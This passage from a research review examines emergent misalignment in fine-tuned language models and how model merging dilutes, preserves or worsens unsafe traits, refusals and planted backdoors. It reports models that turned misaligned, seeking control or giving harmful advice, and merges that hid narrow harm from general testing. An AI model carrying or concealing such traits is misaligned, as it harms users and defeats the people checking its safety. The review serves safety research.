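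The effect is less universal than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result and tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Only two became misaligned consistently across repeated runs, and larger models were more susceptible. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the two code datasets and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the security-course version. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o was absent, or even reversed, in this model.

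Some of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. On average, the code versions produced misalignment rates about half as high as the advice versions did.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early often prevents broad misalignment. With medical data, it kept misalignment from spreading to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. If the model has already learned its task by then, the broad misalignment must come largely from later weight changes, which would be linkage. They add that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the training subject was closer in meaning to the behaviour they tested.

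### What the misaligned models have in common

Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for a common cause in the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes text. They computed

v = (average activation on misaligned answers) − (average activation on aligned answers)

for models trained on different harmful datasets. By Li and colleagues' account, the resulting directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and adding or removing the direction could induce or reduce misalignment. Removing it also worked across models. This suggests that different kinds of bad advice cause much the same broad change. It doesn't show which weights are responsible, because many different weight changes can produce the same activations.

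Haseeb and Tahir looked for the responsible components, concentrating on attention heads, which are small units that move information between positions in the text. They copied each head's output, one at a time, from a misaligned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activations in the misaligned direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three training subjects. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would be less than one in a thousand.

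They then ran the misaligned models, replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model. The test was small, with 16 answers to each of nine questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
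| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the replacement didn't just break the models. Between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment remained, so these heads are only part of the mechanism. This would be linkage only if the narrow lesson also survived the replacement. Even then, a merge search could use it only with a coefficient for each head.

Nadaf tested whether the common structure exists before any harmful training. He ran the same answers through the untouched Qwen model twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. Only the prompt changed, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. These differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and the subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

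Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong causal evidence, though it comes from a single model.

Removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. This resembles pleiotropy but doesn't establish it, because, as Nadaf points out, the narrow and broad scores come from the same alignment rating, so anything that makes the answers more aligned lowers both. Giving reckless advice on one subject may also be part of the broad trait rather than a separate skill that could have been preserved.

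Two of Nadaf's other experiments act on the weights, which is closer to what a merge can do. In one, training could not update certain weights along the persona directions, and misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. In the other, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from finished task vectors. This component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it didn't reduce the broad misalignment. A structure can therefore be hard to remove from the weights even when it is easy to find in the activations.

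Li and colleagues dispute that there is one general misalignment direction. They included datasets other than bad advice, such as insecure code and harmless but unpopular tastes (for example, liking out-of-tune recorder solos), and compared the resulting directions.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
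| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The similarity follows the format of the data more than its harmfulness. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3%.

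This limits what the other results show, because Haseeb and Tahir used only the three advice datasets, as did Nadaf's comparison of finished models. The evidence for a shared mechanism is good for models that learned to give bad advice, but much weaker for other models. A defence built around one direction could make some parent models worse.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. They used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the training data, and this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. That figure probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because they averaged over groups of prompts and reported the result for the layer that worked best.

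Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, got a compatible result with a cleaner design. They crossed three subjects with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained a model on harmful answers from one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. Testing a parent model only with requests for advice could therefore miss misalignment it learned from summarising documents.

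### Whether safety has its own weights

If refusals had their own weights, a merge could take those from a safe parent and everything else from the skilled one. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored the importance of each weight W for a behaviour as

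importance = |W × ∂L/∂W|

where L is the loss on examples of the behaviour. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They listed the weights that mattered most for refusing harmful requests and crossed off those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

Removing the remaining weights, less than 3% of the total, made the smaller model comply with almost every harmful request. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. Removing the top safety weights without first excluding the shared ones also destroyed the model's safety, but it lowered accuracy to about 0.35. So some weights matter mainly for refusals, but many of the weights most important for safety are also needed for general ability.

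Protecting the safety weights didn't protect the refusals. Wei and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples.

| Share of weights frozen | Unsafe rate after 10 examples | Unsafe rate after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 89% |

They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Nadaf saw a similar outcome when blocking weight updates. The weights behind a parent's refusals and the weight changes that defeat them can therefore be in different places. Copying the safety weights from a safe parent might achieve little if the merged model also inherits the bypass from the skilled parent's other weights.

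Ponkshe and colleagues, whose filtering experiments found no direction that affected safety alone, also compared the updates from different kinds of training. For each update they took the main directions of weight change and measured the overlap between two sets as

overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w)

The columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the two sets of directions, and kᵥ and k_w are the number of directions in each. The overlap is 0 if the sets are at right angles to each other, and 1 if they span the same space or if the space spanned by one contains the other. Harmful training overlapped most with training on mathematics. If there were a special safety subspace, it should have overlapped most with the original alignment training, because harmful training undoes alignment.

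That makes it harder to filter out the harm without losing the skill, but it doesn't prove pleiotropy, because two updates can use the same set of directions in different combinations. Alignment training also takes much longer than either fine-tune, which could account for some of the difference.

The findings of Wei and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the directions in which alignment moved the weights furthest, while Wei and colleagues examined individual weights and excluded those that mattered for other abilities. The traits can look inseparable at the level of directions but partly separable at the level of individual weights.

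*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives the most direct evidence of separable weights in emergent misalignment. The researchers identified a sparse set of weights using one kind of harmful data, removed them, and fine-tuned the model on another kind. Emergent misalignment fell for every pairing of data types. They conclude that these weights are largely separate from those behind benign abilities and the narrow behaviour taught by fine-tuning, which would make the association a case of linkage. A merge search would need control over individual weights to exploit this separation.

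### Useful experts with weakened refusals

Most of this evidence about mechanisms comes from models that researchers made harmful on purpose. Nobody would choose a model trained on dangerous medical advice as a parent for its medical skill. Merge searches usually use parents with a useful skill, such as WizardMath. If harmless training gave such a parent an unsafe trait, it is most likely a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests.

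The difference matters because a parent with weakened refusals may behave well until it is asked for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned one can give a harmful answer to an innocent question. Emergent misalignment also takes different forms. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. Its benchmark measures eight such behaviours separately from refusals and capability, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Without that separation, researchers could easily mistake a finding about persona directions or attention heads for one about lost refusals.

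*RefusalGuard* (2026), which is more relevant to merging, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though not by as much as after harmful training. A modified training method that protects the directions involved in refusals preserved much more of the models' safety and still achieved competitive mathematics scores, so a model doesn't have to lose its refusals to learn mathematics.

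That is encouraging for people who train experts. It is less helpful to someone who downloads a finished one and needs to know whether the skill and the damage can be separated in existing weights. Ponkshe and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained a model on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, but the harm in that model came from the harmful answers. The damage from ordinary mathematics training might be easier to separate, especially if Guo and colleagues are right that it is concentrated in the last layers.

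If the base model never had safety training, a mathematics expert fine-tuned from it may answer harmful requests simply because the base model does. In that case, the expert's task vector contains no unsafe trait, so lowering its coefficient won't make the merged model safer.

A useful expert can also become broadly misaligned without any harmful training data. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, and Askin and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment through harmless prompts. This happened even when the student wrote all the answers itself and the teacher only scored the words. When they kept the teacher fixed and changed the data, for instance by using mathematics problems as prompts, the student inherited a different amount of misalignment, but the teacher determined where it showed up most. A mathematics model made this way could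 have a real skill and a broad unsafe trait in the same task vector, even though its training problems would look harmless to anyone who inspected them.

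## Whether merging separates the unsafe trait from the skill

Lowering a parent's merging coefficient shrinks the weight changes behind its skill and its unsafe trait by the same proportion. But the two behaviours don't have to weaken equally, because a model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights. If the trait faded sooner, some coefficient might remove it and keep the skill.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how quickly two behaviours of the same parent model fade in a merge. Both behaviours were harmful, so the results are only limited evidence about useful skills.

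### The dilution experiment

The study used four publicly released LoRA adapters, which are sets of weight changes that a user can add to a base model. For both Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice. Each adapter causes the model to give bad advice like that in its training data, which is a narrow harm, and also causes emergent misalignment, which appears on unrelated questions.

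Zhou and Rodolà mixed each adapter with a partner:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ) ΔW_adapter + λ ΔW_partner

ΔW is a weight change, and λ is the partner's share of the merge. At λ = 0.4, the misaligned adapter has 60% of its original strength.

In each part of the model, they also scaled the partner's change to the same norm as the misaligned adapter's. The norm measures the overall size of a change and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Without this scaling, an equal mix of a large change and a small one would consist mostly of the large one.

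Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found that merging two models equally can preserve one model's skill while losing most of the other's. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful a prompt is and another to refuse harmful prompts. Refusal training changed the weights four to five times as much as grading training did in every layer. After equal merges by four standard methods, the refusal rate on adversarial prompts was 81% to 85%, close to the refusal parent's 88%, but grading accuracy fell from 77% to 13% or less. The larger weight changes may not be the only reason, because three of the four merges still graded no more than 10.5% of prompts correctly when the researchers cut the refusal model's training data to match the grading model's, which shrank its largest changes.

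To measure broad misalignment, Zhou and Rodolà asked eight open questions, for example about boredom, making money quickly and ruling the world. To measure the narrow harm, they moved the same questions into medicine or finance, so that a bored person became a person bored while waiting in a bank. They wrote the financial questions themselves and regard the medical results as the better evidence. A judge model marked an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below a threshold for alignment. Retention is the share of the original behaviour that is left:

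retention = (merge's score − base model's score) / (original adapter's score − base model's score)

The base model scored zero on both kinds of misalignment, so here retention is simply the merge's rate divided by the adapter's.

The judge seems reliable. A second judge model from another developer marked 621 of the answers, and a person marked 62. Their agreement with the first judge, corrected for chance, was 0.79 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Moving the thresholds didn't reverse any comparison in the main experiment. But these checks can't rule out every artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently rapid cure for emergent misalignment was largely due to response lengths in the training data. A benign partner could also change the style of a model's answers and so affect how often they come out misaligned.

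### Broad misalignment fades before the narrow harm

Merging with a benign partner reduced broad misalignment faster than the narrow harm. For the medical adapter on Qwen, retention of the two traits differed by 8 points at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.4, the merged model retained 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow harm.

Across four adapters and seven values of λ, the gap was statistically significant in 22 of 28 comparisons and never significantly reversed. Most exceptions were at the ends of the λ range, where the merge had barely changed the model or both behaviours had nearly disappeared. The comparisons aren't independent, since they come from only four adapters. But the pattern also held on Llama with two other partners, a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter, where 22 of another 28 comparisons were significant.

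Matching the norms didn't create the gap, because the gap was significant at all five tested values of λ when the mathematics adapter kept its natural size. The retrieval adapter at its natural size was so strongly aligned that a 10% share removed both behaviours.

A merge can therefore look safer than it is. Someone who merges a suspicious adapter with a benign one and tests the result only with general questions might find very little wrong, even though the merge could still give bad medical advice more than a third as often as the suspicious adapter did alone.

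These results don't show that merging separates a useful skill from an unsafe trait, because the behaviour that lasted longer was itself harmful. Even if a useful skill lasted just as long, the separation might not help much. In a smaller run on Qwen, λ = 0.2 left 70% of the narrow harm and 55% of the broad misalignment. A merge that kept 70% of a skill would then also keep more than half of the unsafe trait.

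### Why one behaviour fades faster

Broad misalignment and narrow harm both depend mainly on the large weight changes in an adapter, rather than on many small ones that merging would easily dilute. Zhou and Rodolà tested this by deleting parts of an adapter. On Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

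They then kept random subsets of the adapters' changes, testing five subset sizes three times each on both models. The narrow harm survived better in all 30 comparisons, and the difference was significant in 24. They conclude that adapters store the narrow behaviour redundantly, so losing some of the changes damages it less.

Another explanation is that broad misalignment needs a stronger adapter than the narrow harm does. Deleting changes at random also weakens the whole adapter, unless the method scales up the remaining changes, as DARE does. On Qwen, keeping a random 75% of the changes left 48% of the broad misalignment, and mixing in a benign partner at λ = 0.25 left 51%. Keeping a random half left 1%, the same as an equal mix with the partner. The narrow harm also outlasted the broad misalignment when Zhou and Rodolà scaled an adapter down without a partner.

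A single cause can have two effects that appear at different doses. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell disease. The two behaviours may therefore depend on the same weights, a form of pleiotropy, even though they fade at different rates.

The weight-removal experiments in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* give some separate evidence that the unsafe trait and the skill depend on different weights, because models with weights removed still learned the narrow harmful behaviour as well as intact ones did. Both explanations could be true.

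### When both parents have the trait

Merging retained broad misalignment much better when both parents had it. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical adapter with the financial one, so each narrow harm came from one parent and the broad misalignment came from both. For these merges, retention is the merged model's rate divided by a weighted average of the parents' rates. For example, if the parents gave misaligned answers 30% and 40% of the time, an equal-weight merge that gave them 34% of the time would have a retention of 97%.

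| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Over the whole range they tested, up to λ = 0.6, retention with a misaligned partner stayed between 83% and 96%.

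In equal mixes, where each adapter is at half strength, a misaligned adapter merged with a benign one showed almost no broad misalignment, while two misaligned adapters merged together kept nearly all of it. This may be partly because the financial adapters withstood dilution better than the medical ones. But the most likely reason is that the two misaligned adapters push the model in a similar direction, so their half-strength effects add up to a full-strength one. A trait that has disappeared from a merged model's answers may therefore still be present in its weights, but too weak to affect those answers.

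### Abilities that neither parent has

Merging might also combine two harmless parents into a model with a dangerous new ability. Zhou and Rodolà tested a related question with activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activity. One parent was trained to classify this activity, and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle was trained on both tasks together.

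The oracles were tested on extracting a secret word that another model had learned to conceal, a task none of them had trained on. The jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Every merge tested scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge recovered 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill but only 53% of its ability to find the word.

To see why, they looked for the combination of the parents' weight changes that came closest to the joint oracle's:

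minimise ‖ΔW_joint − α ΔW₁ − β ΔW₂‖²

The best α and β accounted for 37% of the joint change's squared norm in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. Using separate coefficients for each part of the model raised this only to 40% and 33%, so finer merging would have helped little. The part of the joint change that combining the parents couldn't reproduce had no effect by itself, but when Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the best combination on Qwen, the success rate rose steadily from 9.7% to 23.7%.

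This is good evidence that merging these parents can't reproduce that oracle. Merges could still go well beyond their parents, since a different set of weights might have the same ability. Akiba and colleagues' merge was far better at mathematics in Japanese than any of its parents, but each parent was already strong in either mathematics or Japanese. Merging seems better at combining strong components than at building an ability that is weak in every parent, but one kind of oracle is limited evidence for a general rule.

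### How the merge rule changes the result

Zhou and Rodolà also compared five merge rules, using 480 answers per setting. These are the results for Qwen with a benign partner at λ = 0.2:

| Merge rule | Broad misalignment left | Narrow harm left |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55% | 70% |
| DARE | 56% | 76% |
| Keeping only the largest changes | 40% | 70% |
| DARE and TIES together | 39% | 59% |
| TIES | 26% | 50% |

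TIES removed the most broad misalignment, but it also removed the most of everything else. It is fairer to compare settings that leave about the same amount of narrow harm. TIES at λ = 0.2 and linear merging at λ = 0.3 both left 50% of the narrow harm, but TIES left 26% of the broad misalignment and linear merging left 34%. At λ = 0.25, linear merging left 57% of the narrow harm and 36% of the broad misalignment, almost the same as DARE with TIES in the table. TIES may be slightly more selective, as Zhou and Rodolà suggest, but most of its effect is equivalent to a lower dose.

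The ranking of the merging rules can also reverse. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged five experts based on small Qwen 3.5 models, for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety, and measured how often the merged models refused HarmBench requests. With 4-billion-parameter experts at their normal training length, the plain average refused 25.5% of requests, while TIES and DARE with TIES merges each refused 53.5%. With the smallest models, the rates were 7% for plain averaging and about 20% for the other two.

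Kozodoi and colleagues think refusal training makes localised changes, which TIES preserves while filtering out noise. The number of parents probably matters too, because plain averaging dilutes all five experts equally, while TIES can better preserve a change found mainly in the safety expert. A merge rule's effect on safety therefore depends on the other parents and on whether the trait is a refusal or a harmful habit.

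Greedy soup, another of their methods, is a very simple search that adds an expert to the average only if doing so improves the merge's score on held-out questions. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that it may exclude the safety expert when that expert lowers accuracy. But its refusal rates, averaged over all training lengths, were almost the same as those of plain averaging (5.1% versus 5.3% for the smallest model, and 19.4% versus 18.8% for the largest). In this small test, selecting for accuracy didn't consistently reduce refusals.

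### Averaging keeps what the parents share

Earlier work found that averaging models can remove an unwanted behaviour while almost fully preserving a useful skill. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained six BERT models, a type of small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each model also learned a different artificial shortcut, such as relying on a meaningless marker in the text. The average of all six models almost completely lost the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual models did. When two models shared a shortcut, their average kept it.

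The same pattern appeared with social bias and memorised text. One tweet classifier was biased by the author's age and another by gender. Merging them cut the age gap in predictions from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender gap from 0.122 to 0.047, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Merging three GPT-2 models that had memorised news articles removed much of the text that only one of them had been trained on, but hardly any of the text that all three had been trained on.

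Averaging also weakens behaviours deliberately planted in a model to appear only when an input contains a hidden signal. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an average reduction of about 75%. On film reviews, planted behaviours that had worked 82% to 100% of the time still worked 35% to 66% of the time after averaging with one clean model. Averaging six models, five of them with different planted behaviours, reduced this to between 4% and 48%, and accuracy stayed at about 93%. The clean model itself mistakenly gave the planted answer to up to 41% of these inputs, so the highest remaining rates partly reflect ordinary errors.

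Dilution doesn't always work so well. When a compromised model had trained for three times as long as its clean partner, one planted behaviour still worked 67% of the time after merging. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also warn that merged models can inherit planted behaviours, and that the weights responsible are hard to separate from those the task needs.

In the studies of film reviews and tweets, every parent had the useful skill, while most of the unwanted behaviours were in only one parent. Averaging keeps what the parents have in common, which in these cases was the useful skill. Merge searches, however, usually start from parents with different skills. If only one parent can do mathematics and only that parent has the unsafe trait, averaging weakens both the skill and the trait.

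Averaging could even preserve an unsafe trait while weakening the parents' skills, if the parents share the trait but not the skills. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, so a mathematics model and a coding model may both refuse fewer harmful requests. The merges of two misaligned adapters make this outcome plausible, but those adapters were trained on harmful advice, and weakened refusals might not survive merging in the same way.

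### Merging a model back towards its base

For comparison, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models to correct the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. Instruction-tuned models have had further training to make them helpful and safe, so here the same task vector contains both a useful skill and a safe trait.

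IFEval measured the skill by checking whether a model follows explicit instructions, for example about length or format. ToxiGen, a test based on hate speech, measured safety, with higher scores meaning a safer model. WMDP measured hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer.

| Model and share of instruction-tuned weights | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 0 (base) | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
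| Gemma-3-12B, 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 0.8 | 67.1 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 0.9 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 1 (instruction-tuned) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0 (base) | 29.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 (instruction-tuned) | 71.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The instruction-tuned Gemma lost 1 point on IFEval and 28 points on ToxiGen when just 10% of it was replaced with its base model. The merge kept 98% of the improvement in following instructions but only 35% of the improvement in safety. In Qwen, the same step removed all of the safety improvement and about a third of the instruction-following skill. Merging with even a single coefficient can therefore separate a useful skill from a safety-related trait, but here the safe behaviour disappeared first.

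Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, probably because both parents had inherited most of it from the base model. Hu and colleagues write that no merge was less safe than the publicly available base model, but this is only approximately true of their results. Some Qwen merges scored up to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and most merges had slightly more hazardous knowledge than either parent. These differences are small and could be noise, but merging doesn't guarantee a result between the two parents.

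Gemma scored exactly 43.2 on ToxiGen as a base model and in the first three merges, which suggests that the test has a floor there and can't measure any further loss of safety.

The same data show how choosing a merge by its score on one benchmark could affect safety. Nine evenly spaced Gemma merges, with shares from 0.1 to 0.9, averaged 48.1 on ToxiGen. The merge with the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge exam, had a share of 0.4 and scored 43.3 on ToxiGen, about 5 points less safe than the average. The merge with the best IFEval score had a share of 0.9 and was about 10 points safer than the average.

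## What merge searches did to safety when it was measured

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) ran an evolutionary merge search that scored only capability, then measured the safety of the resulting models. The searched merges were less safe than merges of the same parents chosen by grid search, and in two of three cases they were less safe than any parent. In those two cases, however, the merges were no more accurate than the best parent, and the fitness function rewarded something other than accuracy, which makes the results less clear evidence of hitchhiking.

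The study used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and is more than two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. The comparison still matters because no later merge search appears to have repeated it.

### How the search worked

The parents included experts, or models fine-tuned for one field, such as OpenBioLLM for biomedicine and MAmmoTH for science and mathematics. Hammoud and colleagues tested a pair of parents for STEM subjects, a pair for biology and a set of three.

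In their version of the merge formula, one of the parents serves as the base, and it doesn't matter in principle which one. With two parents, A and B, a plain merge is

θ_merge = θ_A + λ(θ_B − θ_A)

The merged model is parent A at λ = 0 and parent B at λ = 1, and above 1 it continues past B in the same direction. TIES also drops the smallest entries of θ_B − θ_A before adding the difference.

Using a parent as the base can remove that parent's safety training. Suppose A is a chat model with safety training, and B is an expert fine-tuned from the same original model without safety training. The difference θ_B − θ_A then contains B's expert training minus A's safety training, so raising λ removes A's refusals even if B's training data contained nothing harmful.

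To choose the coefficients, they adapted the CMA-ES search that Akiba and colleagues had introduced. The original search counted correct answers. The new one used cross-entropy, which measures how improbable a candidate merge finds a given reference answer:

loss = − average of log p(next token of the reference answer)

A token is a word or part of a word. A merge that gives every token of the reference answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives them 0.4 has a loss of 0.92.

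Each expert model received a few sample questions from its field, then wrote new questions and the reference answers to them. For the version of the search that also scored safety, an uncensored model wrote harmful questions, such as how to kill someone, and all the parent models responded to them. The classifier Llama Guard 2 identified the refusals, and the program chose one at random as the reference answer, discarding any question that no parent refused. The search then minimised a weighted combination of the loss on expert answers and the loss on refusals.

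Hammoud and colleagues measured the alignment score by giving each finished merge harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and using Llama Guard to judge the answers. They compared the searches with a grid search, which tried a fixed set of coefficients and kept the merge with the best benchmark accuracy.

### What happened to safety

These are the results for merges made with TIES. The middle columns show alignment scores in percent.

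| Parents | Parents' alignment | Grid search | Evolution, capability only | Evolution with refusals | Accuracy of the capability-only merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM pair | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 | No better than the best parent |
| Biology pair | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 | Better than the aligned parent |
| Three parents | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 | No better than the best parent |

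Capability-only evolution scored 11 points below grid search on the STEM pair, 10 points below on the biology pair and 27 points below with three parents. The three-parent merge gave unsafe answers to about half of the harmful prompts.

Grid search also selects for capability, so this gap measures the difference between two ways of selecting, not the effect of selection as defined at the start. To isolate that effect, the study would have needed the average safety of merges with random coefficients.

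### Why hitchhiking alone doesn't fit

In the STEM and three-parent runs, the merged models became less safe but were no more accurate than their best parent. If an unsafe trait were inherited along with a skill, the merged models should have gained some of that skill.

Hitchhiking also has trouble explaining how far safety fell. To put the three runs on one scale, take

u = (safest parent − merge) / (safest parent − least safe parent)

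using alignment scores. A value of 0 means that the merge is as safe as its safest parent, and 1 means that it is as unsafe as its least safe one.

| Parents | Grid search | Evolution, capability only | Evolution with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM pair | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| Biology pair | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Three parents | 0.57 | 1.60 | 0.56 |

A merge that simply inherited part of each parent's behaviour would have a u between 0 and 1. The STEM merge is slightly outside that range. It scored 3.2 points below its less safe parent, a difference that would need about 1,800 independent prompts to reach twice its standard error. The three-parent merge scored 16 points below its least safe parent, a difference that would need fewer than 80 prompts to reach the same threshold.

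One possible cause is epistasis, or interference between the parents. This interference would have to depend on the particular coefficients that the evolutionary search found, because grid search merged the same three parents with the same rule and got 76.5.

The coefficients could also have been too large. If an expert's changes weaken refusals, a coefficient above 1 weakens them further than in the expert itself, so the merge can be less safe than its parents even without interference. Such overshooting is plausible because Akiba and colleagues' search raised its three coefficients to a total of nearly 2. It would be a form of hitchhiking if the large coefficients had also improved skill, but they don't seem to have done so here. Comparing the coefficients from grid search and evolution, and testing each parent's changes alone at the same strength, would help distinguish overshooting from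 interference.

The biology pair fits hitchhiking better because its capability-only merge was both more accurate and less safe than the aligned parent. The merge gave unsafe answers to 20.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 2.1% for the parent.

It is less clear that selection was responsible. The two parents' alignment scores average 73.1, and the searched merge scored 79.8. If random merges of this pair also averaged around 73, selection for capability would have made the result safer than a random merge. But the merges of Gemma with its own base showed that behaviour doesn't follow the parents' average closely enough to rely on that figure. Still, a merge safer than its parents' average is weak evidence that selection spread the unsafe trait.

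### The score rewarded imitation

Hammoud and colleagues chose merges by grid search and by evolutionary search, and the two methods also scored merges differently. Grid search kept merges that answered benchmark questions correctly, while evolutionary search kept those that assigned a high probability to the experts' own answers.

Those goals can diverge. Suppose an expert answers a question with a single number, and one candidate merge works through the problem step by step before giving the same number. The candidate is right, but its loss is high because it was unlikely to begin with the number. A second candidate that copies the expert's terse style has a lower loss. The procedure also doesn't check that the expert's answer is correct, so a merge can score better by repeating the expert's mistakes.

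The problem is worse with two parents. One serves as the base, so only the other writes questions and answers, and every reference answer in the capability-only search comes from it. The easiest way for a merged model to reproduce those answers is to become more like that parent, whether or not this improves accuracy. If that parent is also the less safe one, the merged model inherits its weaker refusals.

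This would explain how a search could reduce safety without increasing accuracy. It resembles hitchhiking, because the unsafe trait spreads by accompanying something that selection favours. But here selection favours resemblance to one parent rather than a skill, so a search that scored correct answers might not have the same effect.

Imitation doesn't so easily explain a merge that is less safe than every parent, because copying an unsafe parent perfectly would only make the merge equally unsafe. Imitation could still contribute, because language models tend to generate text to which they assign high probability. A merge that exaggerates an expert's changes might therefore assign even higher probabilities to the expert's answers than the expert does, and the loss could be lowest when the coefficient on those changes is above 1. This can't be confirmed from the published alignment scores.

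Hammoud and colleagues did one experiment that bears directly on the confound. In the capability-only search on the biology pair, they replaced the generated questions with real benchmark questions. Alignment rose from 79.8 to 89.7, although the fitness function still contained no safety data. This nearly matched grid search's 89.3 and cut the loss relative to the aligned parent from 18.1 points to 8.2.

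So more than half of that loss depended on which questions the search used. The remaining 8 points could come from hitchhiking or from having an unsafe parent in the merge. Repeating the experiment with the three parents would be more informative, because their merge had the largest unexplained drop.

### Adding refusals to the score

When the search also scored refusals, alignment rose by 16 points on each pair and by 27 points with three parents. Hammoud and colleagues report that this didn't sacrifice accuracy.

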